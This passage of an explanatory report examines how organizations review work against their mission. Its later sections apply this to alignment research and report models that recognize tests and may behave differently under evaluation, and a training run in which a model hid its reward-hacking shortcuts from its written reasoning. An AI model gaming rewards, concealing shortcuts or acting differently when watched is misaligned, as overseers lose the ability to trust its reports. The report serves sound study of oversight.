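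Two of the games show how Bentley measured bias. The program scored them almost identically, at 4.34 and 4.36, but the leading side was 4 ahead on material in one and level in the other. A good player should bet about the same on both, so betting more on the game with the material lead shows a bias toward the simple measure.

Employees whose explanations stayed private became more biased when they started betting for the boss. They remained more biased in the last round than in the first, although the bonus no longer gave them any reason to be. Employees whose boss read the explanations kept betting as they had before.

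Everyone in the experiment wrote explanations, but these helped only when the person deciding the bonus would read them. A thoughtful written section in a review report is likely to do as little good as the private explanations did if the report is filed unread. The bias also lingered, so staff may not see a measure's flaws any more clearly after the organization has removed the stakes. A review therefore needs at least one person who never worked under those stakes.

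The explanations helped even though the boss had no way to check them. The benefit might not last, because an employee who writes to the same boss every quarter will learn what the boss likes to read, much as grant applicants do with reviewers. Explanations also take time to write and read, and Strategic Finance suggests that an organization that doesn't have time for them all year should at least use them when it introduces new measures.

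### Quarterly reviews in the US government

The US government has held scheduled reviews on a large scale since the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which updated the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. Under the 2010 act, agencies set a few priority goals, and their leaders must review the data on those goals at least once a quarter. According to *Data-Driven Decision Making*, a page by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, these reviews should cover progress in the latest quarter, the overall trend, the likelihood of reaching the planned level and, if necessary, ways to improve.

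None of this requires anyone to ask whether the goal still serves the mission, so an agency with the wrong goal could pass every review. GAO describes separate reviews of agencies' broader strategic objectives, in which officials assess all kinds of evidence and list the actions needed. These come closer to a mission review, but researchers have mostly studied the quarterly reviews.

Brookings' *Do performance reforms change how federal managers manage?* reports that taking part in the 1993 law's processes, or in the program ratings that the Bush administration introduced later, generally had little direct effect on whether managers used data to improve their work. Moynihan and Kroll (2016), in *Performance Management Routines That Work?*, found better results for the 2010 law. They analyzed GAO's surveys of federal managers from 2007 and 2012–13. According to a summary by the IBM Center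 for The Business of Government (2016), managers who experienced the law's new routines, including the quarterly reviews, reported using data more to measure performance, manage programs, solve problems and manage employees. Well-run reviews were associated with more use of data than poorly run ones.

The outcome in all of this research is how much managers say they use data, not how much progress they make on a mission. The same people reported on the reviews and on their own habits, so a manager who likes data could easily score high on both. Managers can also make real use of data while the mission is failing, as when the veterans' hospitals paid a great deal of attention to waiting times during the years when staff were falsifying them.

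GAO's own findings are mixed. In 2015 GAO found that managers' reported use of data had generally not improved between 2007 and 2013. Nearly all of the 22 agencies that held in-person reviews said the reviews had helped them make progress on their goals, but they were judging their own reviews. A later GAO report again found no general improvement, but managers whose programs had gone through the reviews reported using data more than others did. Most likely, the reviews help the managers who take part, but too few take part to raise the average. Alternatively, agencies may have chosen to review programs whose managers were already keen to use data.

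*Tools of Control?* (Kroll and Moynihan, 2021) extended the analysis to four surveys between 2000 and 2017. The 2010 law was still associated with more purposeful use of data. The Bush administration's ratings, by contrast, showed a partisan pattern, and Kroll and Moynihan warn that reforms that depend on employees' willingness can fail if staff see them as a way for one side to impose control. A charity or a laboratory could have the same problem if its staff believe that a new director called a review to get rid of the old director's projects.

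A Brookings (2016) paper on the same surveys recommends that quarterly reviews discuss why the goals are important and what managers can learn from the measures about how to manage. The first question is close to Heilmeier's "who cares?", and the agencies could easily have added it to every meeting.

### What debriefs can and can't show

The strongest quantitative evidence for any kind of review is for debriefs, which the military calls after-action reviews. In a debrief, team members go over something they have just finished. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021) lists the usual questions: what the team expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what to improve.

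In 2013 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Performance measures included simulator scores, hospital records, and ratings by experts or by the participants themselves. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across a mixture of training outcomes.

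Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%. Their percentages match areas under the bell curve. Someone 0.67 standard deviations above the average of the group without debriefs does better than about 75% of that group, while an average member does better than about 50%. The 25% is therefore a difference in percentile rank and doesn't mean that a team with debriefs got 25% more done.

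The effect is still large for a meeting that lasted 18 minutes on average, but it is weak evidence that debriefs keep an organization on its mission. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real settings showed a somewhat smaller effect, 0.56. The effect was nearly twice as large in studies that used subjective ratings as in those that used objective results. The aim was also usually clear. When pediatric trainees practice resuscitating a newborn, everyone knows the goal, and the debrief is about how to reach it. In a mission review, the team has to ask whether it is pursuing the right goal.

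Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also left out meetings held mainly to judge people. They cite research on performance appraisal showing that people who fear consequences become defensive and share less, and that raters are less accurate when they know decisions depend on their ratings. A mission review that can end a program has the same drawbacks. The best answer is probably to hold two kinds of meeting. In one, the staff go over recent work with no decisions at stake. In the other, held less often, people with authority decide what to keep, change or stop. The staff should choose what passes from the first meeting to the second, or they will soon expect to be judged in both.

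Researchers disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size of 0.75 with an impartial facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. QIC-WD, drawing on Keiser and Arthur, reports that team debriefs work better when teams lead them. Team-led debriefs may suit a hospital team after an emergency, but they are risky for a mission review because surrogation is hard to see from inside the team.

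### Reviews that change nothing

Reviews most often fail by becoming a form that people fill in on time without anything happening as a result. Most US agencies complied with the 2010 law on paper. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, 20 of the 23 agencies that GAO surveyed held their reviews at least once a quarter. That figure doesn't show whether the reviews were useful, and Government Executive (2015) reported that five agencies did not run them in line with the requirements, guidance or leading practices, and that the Department of Homeland Security was not holding them in person at all.

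A few habits make this less likely. The people who can change the work should attend the review meeting and read the report beforehand, so the report should be short. One person should argue for stopping the work, and this role should rotate so that nobody gets a reputation for it. The organization should not track how many reviews lead to a change, because reviewers would then make small changes to show that they are doing their job.

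Reviews also fail when the reviewers are responsible for the program. In 19 of the 23 agencies, the chief operating officer led the reviews, alone or with the official in charge of performance. A chief operating officer has the advantage of being able to move money and people the same day. But an official who has approved a goal and told Congress about it is badly placed to accept that it was the wrong goal.

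An outside chair can ask awkward questions. The chair doesn't have to know the work as well as the staff do, as long as the staff supply the evidence and the chair controls the agenda and writes the conclusions. Somebody other than the head of the program should choose and pay the chair. Someone from a different field will be more independent but easier to mislead. Li found the same tradeoff between knowledge and independence in grant committees.

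The review of NASA's Constellation program shows the value and limits of an outside chair. Constellation began in the mid-2000s and aimed to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. In 2009 the White House asked a panel led by Norman Augustine, a retired head of Lockheed Martin, to review the country's plans for human spaceflight. NASA was building a rocket, Ares I, whose first job was to carry crews to the International Space Station. The panel judged that Ares I would probably not be ready before 2017, but NASA then planned to bring the station down in early 2016. Engineers could have met every remaining technical milestone and still delivered the rocket too late for its first job. The panel also argued that planners should choose the goals of human spaceflight before choosing destinations, which is much like restating the mission without naming a measure.

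In February 2010 President Obama proposed canceling Constellation. Congress agreed to end the program but kept its crew capsule, Orion, and ordered a new heavy rocket, and much of the work stayed with the same contractors. The panel could only advise, and its advice mattered because a new president was willing to act on it. But members of Congress whose districts built the hardware also had a say, and they kept much of what he wanted to end.

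### Fixed end dates

Often nobody has the power to stop a program, or the person who has it would rather not face the staff. If the program has a fixed end date, it closes unless somebody makes the case for continuing it, so nobody has to argue for closing it.

Texas has used this method since 1977. State agencies come up for review, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. A commission made up mostly of legislators first examines the agency and recommends changes. Legislators have closed or merged dozens of agencies this way, but they renew most, often with new rules. They can also use the deadline as leverage. In 2017 they held up the renewal of several agencies, including the board that licenses the state's doctors, to force a special session on unrelated bills.

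The review date should leave enough time for the work to show results. Reviews with the power to stop a program should be rare, because reviewers sometimes make mistakes and each review adds to the risk. The table shows the chance that a sound program survives five years if each review has a small, independent chance of wrongly ending it.

| Reviews that can end the program | 2% chance of error each time | 5% chance | 10% chance |
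|---|---|---|---|
| One, after five years | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| One a year | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| One a quarter | 67% | 36% | 12% |

The losses would be smaller if the same people did every review and tended to repeat their judgments, but the pattern would be similar. Frequent reviews catch bad programs sooner, which is a good reason to hold them every quarter without the power to stop anything. That power is better saved for a date that everyone knows in advance.

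When the date of a renewal decision is known, good people start looking for other jobs a year before it, and the rest spend that year preparing the case for renewal. They will be tempted to time their best results for the deadline, as the job-training centers did with the end of the financial year. The organization can reduce the pressure by promising staff a year's pay or another post if the program closes. This costs money, but without it the people who know best whether the work still serves the mission would risk their jobs by saying that it doesn't.

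## How the remedies fit alignment research groups

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend. Some groups work on how models are trained, some examine finished models for aims that nobody gave them, and some build monitors that catch harmful actions as they happen. These groups need measures as much as schools and clinics do, but researchers have hardly studied how alignment groups use them. The evidence is a handful of cases, mostly recent and mostly reported by the people involved.

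### What is unusual about these groups

Nobody can observe for years whether alignment research has achieved its aim. Battery researchers can test whether a battery holds its charge, but alignment researchers worry most about a capable system that behaves well under supervision and does harm once it gets the chance. Good behavior today is weak evidence that a system won't do this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training just taught their models to game the tests.

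Qualified reviewers are also scarce. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the number of full-time researchers in one branch of the field at 30 to 60. Judging by the Norwegian grant scores, a funder needs 8 to 14 independent reviews to rank a proposal reliably. If a branch has 45 researchers and 12 of them belong to the group under review, 14 reviewers would be 42% of the other 33, before excluding the group's former colleagues, co-authors and friends.

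Many alignment research groups work inside companies that sell the models they study. A worrying result can delay a launch, and a reassuring one can help sell the product. Even a researcher with no bonus tied to a score knows which result the rest of the company wants.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A company that wants several measures of safety can choose from many benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on these benchmarks with the models' general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its safety scores go up, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

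Using more benchmarks can make the problem worse. Suppose five safety benchmarks each correlate with general ability at 0.8, and whatever else affects one score has nothing in common with what affects the others. Ability then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in each score, and other things for 36%. Averaging the five leaves the part due to ability untouched and divides the rest by five, to about 7%. The correlation between the average and ability is

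0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.36/5) ≈ 0.95

The company now has a more precise measure of general ability labeled "safety". The result would be better if the five benchmarks also shared a part that reflected only safety, because averaging would keep that part too. But a group has to show that such a part exists before relying on it.

Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate, with data, from general improvements in ability. This rule is good for deciding what an alignment group should take credit for, but less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, because some kinds of safety improve with ability. A model that understands its instructions better will make fewer dangerous mistakes in following them, which benefits its users even if the alignment group did not cause the improvement.

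The 2024 correlations describe models that companies have since replaced. The more basic problem since then has been missing scores. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the leading companies consistently report results on ability benchmarks but not on most safety benchmarks. Using several measures to correct one another doesn't work if companies don't publish them. Separating safety from ability also requires a good measure of ability, and those measures are becoming less useful. The same post reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

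### Tests that a model can recognize

Hiding a measure from staff is hard, and in alignment research the model being tested may also recognize the test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or of Anthropic, and disagreed mainly on this point. METR thought that models' ability to recognize tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

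Tests have to resemble ordinary use, because a model can recognize a style of test even if the questions change every quarter. A company could mix tests into a large volume of real work, so that a model that can't tell them apart has to behave well everywhere. Its success depends on how closely the tests imitate real work, and the researchers building them can only guess at what a model notices.

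Researchers can also make a model less inclined to treat its situation as a test. Anthropic's staff did this with a Claude Sonnet model by steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. The check is useful, though researchers can't confirm that they have suppressed every form of recognition.

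### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

The clearest case of a measure that became unreliable once it affected reward comes from Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to check for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

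A team that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Nobody on the team had to cheat or stood to gain, because the penalty applied to the model. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning lowers it as reliably as not taking the shortcut. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The account is probably accurate, since companies rarely have a reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, but it covers one run at one company, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

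An alignment group therefore has to keep its audit measures out of model training as well as staff bonuses. A policy may not be enough, since Google's penalty was an accident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also points to a disclosure that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, and adds "quite a lot." Groups could log every signal that affects training and have someone check each audit measure against the log before each run. If a measure does leak into training, the group can't trust it again for that model, because the training has already changed the model. It would need a different measure or a version of the model from before the leak.

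Like the laboratory results in British patients' records, written reasoning is something the work produces anyway, so researchers only have to avoid grading it.

### A change of course at Google DeepMind

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind studies a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to understand a model's workings in full. It now looks for problems that have to be solved for advanced AI to go well, chooses those it is well placed to work on, and measures its progress on proxy tasks.

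A proxy task is a kind of measure. For example, a team that wants to detect lying in future models might score its tools on how often they catch present models in lies the researchers already know about. Such a task is useful because researchers can learn from the results that they were wrong. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), given the day after the posts appeared, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, drew on Anthropic's steering work, where the simple technique did better than more complex ones. Without a task to score them on, a team can go on refining the complex methods for years because they are more interesting.

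This looks like a mission review that worked, because the team restated its aim and gave up much of what it had been doing. But one commenter on the post objected to what the team chose instead, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, least of all before they had the theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

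*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by the blogger yogesh, argues that when a team keeps two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behavior, "the metric one eats the other." The post's example is a newer kind of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. It can make up thoughts that were never there, and researchers can't trace a description back to the part of the activity that led to it, so yogesh thinks the tool fails on both scoreboards. The post advises teams to commit to one or the other.

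The fear is reasonable, since a proxy task invites surrogation. But the older approach also had an unwritten measure, which was whether other interpretability researchers found an explanation insightful. Those researchers are a few dozen experts who mostly know each other, and their approval is at least as easy to win without helping anyone as success on a proxy task. A team could reduce both risks by changing its proxy tasks whenever its methods start to fit them too closely, and by reserving part of everyone's time for work with no task attached. Researchers elsewhere, including some at OpenAI, are still pursuing the more ambitious kind of interpretability, so the field is not relying on a single approach. A year is too short to tell which approach was right.

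### What METR could see at Anthropic

The fullest record of outside judgment concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company writes reports in which it argues how much risk its models pose, and METR reviews parts of them. METR began with a pilot (METR, 2025), then reviewed possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. In May it published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on whether AI that automates research could lead to catastrophe. Two reviews of the August report came out in the fall, one by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and one by METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*.

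| Review | What the reviewers could see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| METR, March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other material | Models that recognize tests may have weakened the alignment assessment |
| METR, May 2026, automated research | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
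| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| METR, November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight." They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and prompted only minor edits, which did not change the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low but called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic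 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

Even limited access therefore mattered. But reviewers who have only a report can check little beyond its reasoning. They can't identify tests that nobody ran or question engineers who disagreed.

Anthropic changed the terms just before that review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators who have expertise and hold no equity in it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what the team publishes. It can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

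That right mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evaluators saw far more than their colleagues had and could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interest, and outside readers cannot tell how much each influenced the redactions.

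Six weeks earlier Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safeguards, scientists with different incentives could join in, and anyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. Her last point is the most relevant to a field with few reviewers, because readers who see only a verdict cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

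SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured reviewer. It publicly rejected the argument of one report and disputed part of two others. Its March and May reviews also came in two versions, because Anthropic was revising its text during the reviews and METR expected the public reports to change to match. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. The reviews changed documents, and METR, like the panel that reviewed NASA's Constellation program, can only advise and has no power to stop a training run or a launch.

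Stricter rules on independence would also exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, because most of them have worked with the people who build them. The grant committees Li studied faced the same tradeoff between expertise and independence. A second evaluator from a different background would be better than a ban on ties. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it is talking to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

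### Program managers without a clear target

An ARPA-style program is said to need quantifiable goals and a way to track progress toward them. Alignment research has some goals like this. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks grant applicants to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A program manager can track progress on the first, because researchers can stage 100 attempts at sabotage and count how many a monitor catches. The second has no such count, because a system that attempts nothing dangerous for a year may only have lacked a good opportunity.

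Britain has tried both a program manager and a grant fund. The program manager is at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body whose program directors follow the ARPA model, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains. David Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 on the idea that mathematical proof could give strong guarantees about what an AI system will do. One part of the program would build tools for writing and checking such proofs, and another would pay a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use those tools.

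In November 2025 ARIA dropped the second part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to pay for, and that he would more likely than not select nobody. It had not occurred to him that he could call off a competition so late. When he told the agency's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

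This is the best example in the field of someone using the power to stop. The plan had gone out of date in under two years, and no missed milestone could have revealed this because the team did not exist yet. It also matters that the question came from someone above the program who had no part in designing it. The account is the agency's own, applicants who had spent weeks on proposals presumably saw the decision differently, and nobody can know what the team would have built.

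The program now focuses on a broader set of proof tools, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the new focus as tools and cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a firewall, mathematically proven to be secure, that would protect systems such as power grids. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, has replaced him as director, and he is now its technical adviser.

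The new target fits the ARPA model much better, because a firewall either has a proof or it doesn't, and Dalrymple notes that information technology gives quicker feedback. He also argues that a proof is harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. But people still have to write the statement being proved, and proving the wrong statement is a familiar failure. The new target also poses a risk to the mission. Securing power grids is worth doing, and the same tools may one day help people check work done by AI, but a secure firewall doesn't make a model pursue what people intend. A program can drift toward whatever it can verify, with good reasons at every step. ARIA should ask at each review whether the tools are being used on AI systems themselves.

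The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its Alignment Project more like an ordinary grant fund. The call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. By August 2026 the institute had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Spreading money over many small grants is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, and a director with a single target would be more likely to steer all of it toward work with countable results.

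The funders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, and OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. There is no sign that the funders have influenced the choice of projects, and the institute could make this easy to check by publishing who scored each proposal and who paid for it. The institute will face a harder problem when the first grants end, because it will have to compare 60 projects in different disciplines, and the easiest thing to compare will be the number of papers.

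### A worked example: a group of twelve

This section uses an invented example, a twelve-person alignment research group at a company that sells a chatbot. The group's mission is to ensure that the company's models tell users the truth even when a lie would earn a better rating. Its benchmark is the percentage of 1,000 test conversations in which a model does so, and the score has risen for three quarters in a row. Managers are pleased and will soon add the score to the group's objectives for next year. The advice for this group is inferred from the cases above and from research on other kinds of work, and nobody has tested it.

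The group first has to find out how much of the rise in the benchmark score it caused. It asks the company to train a second version of each model without the group's methods, and runs the benchmark on both versions.

| | Start | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the group's methods | 62 | 66 | 71 | 77 |
| Without them | 62 | 65 | 69 | 73 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

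Eleven of the 15 points would have come anyway as the models improved. With 1,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.9 points, so the final 4-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce, and the earlier gaps could be noise. The group has probably achieved something, but much less than the chart in the managers' slides suggests.

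Next, the group needs an audit measure with a known answer. Colleagues outside the group take eight copies of the model and train four of them to lie about one topic each. The group then has two weeks to identify those four. Guessing would identify all four once in 70 attempts, and would find two of them on average. If the group's benchmark score is the highest it has ever been, but the group finds only two of the four and wrongly names two honest copies, its tools have done no better than guessing.

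Planted lies may differ from the ones that training produces by accident, so a good result would not prove that the tools work on real models. A bad result is more informative, because there is little reason to trust tools that miss planted lies to find accidental ones. The company keeps both the planted topics and the results out of all training and everyone's performance review.

The group has three reviewers. One works on the same problem at another organization. One comes from a field that has long dealt with deception, such as fraud detection. The third is on a product team that has tried to use the group's tools and can say whether they helped. Someone other than the group's head or the head of the product chooses the reviewers. They read 50 conversations drawn at random instead of the group's summary, and each writes down a judgment before they meet. If the company insists on removing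 something from the outside reviewers' published comments, the reviewers say so and describe the kind of evidence removed, as METR did.

At the end of each of the first three quarters, the group spends half a day going over its work, with no decision at stake. At the end of the year, the reviewers join it for a full-day meeting that follows the four steps of a mission review and ends in a decision. A new generation of models should prompt an extra meeting. The group has a fixed end date, two years away. Grants usually run longer, but ARIA's plan went out of date in less than two years, so a five-year term would be risky.

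All this takes about 72 working days a year: 18 for the quarterly meetings, 12 for the annual one, 30 for colleagues to prepare the planted models and 12 for the reviewers. That is just under 3% of the roughly 2,640 days that twelve people work in a year. The comparison models also need computing, which could be the largest expense, and the company may refuse to pay for it. The group could then make the comparison on smaller models, which would be cheaper but less convincing.

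One named person should have the power to stop a line of work, such as a research director whose own objectives don't include release dates. The director can do this without anyone losing their job, because the company has promised every member another post if the group closes. If the director overrules the reviewers, the director records the reasons for next year's reviewers to read. Members can also drop their own projects without waiting for a meeting.

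In this case the director keeps the group and removes the benchmark from its objectives. The company still runs the benchmark every quarter to see whether anything gets worse. Work on raising the score stops, and six people spend the next two quarters finding out why their tools missed two of the planted lies. The score may well stall during that time, and managers need to know this in advance.

These remedies don't remove the company's interest in selling its chatbot. The director is still an employee, and the company could fire them over an unwelcome decision. Outside reviewers who can publish make that harder to do quietly, but they can't do more without a regulator behind them.

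### Nobody has compared ways of running such groups

No published study appears to have compared one way of running alignment research groups with another. Such a comparison would be hard because there are few groups, they differ in size, funding, talent and subject all at once, and researchers would have to agree on what counts as a better result. ARIA, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each changed one group or arrangement at a time, with no comparison.

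A fund such as the Alignment Project could test annual mission reviews by randomly assigning half of its 60 projects to receive them, with an outside chair, while the other half submit ordinary progress reports. After two years, judges who don't know which projects had reviews would assess the work. With 30 projects in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.72 standard deviations. Studies found an effect of roughly that size for team debriefs, which had much clearer goals, so the test would probably miss a smaller but still worthwhile benefit. If several funders pooled their grants to put 120 projects in each group, the test would have the same chance of detecting an effect half as large.
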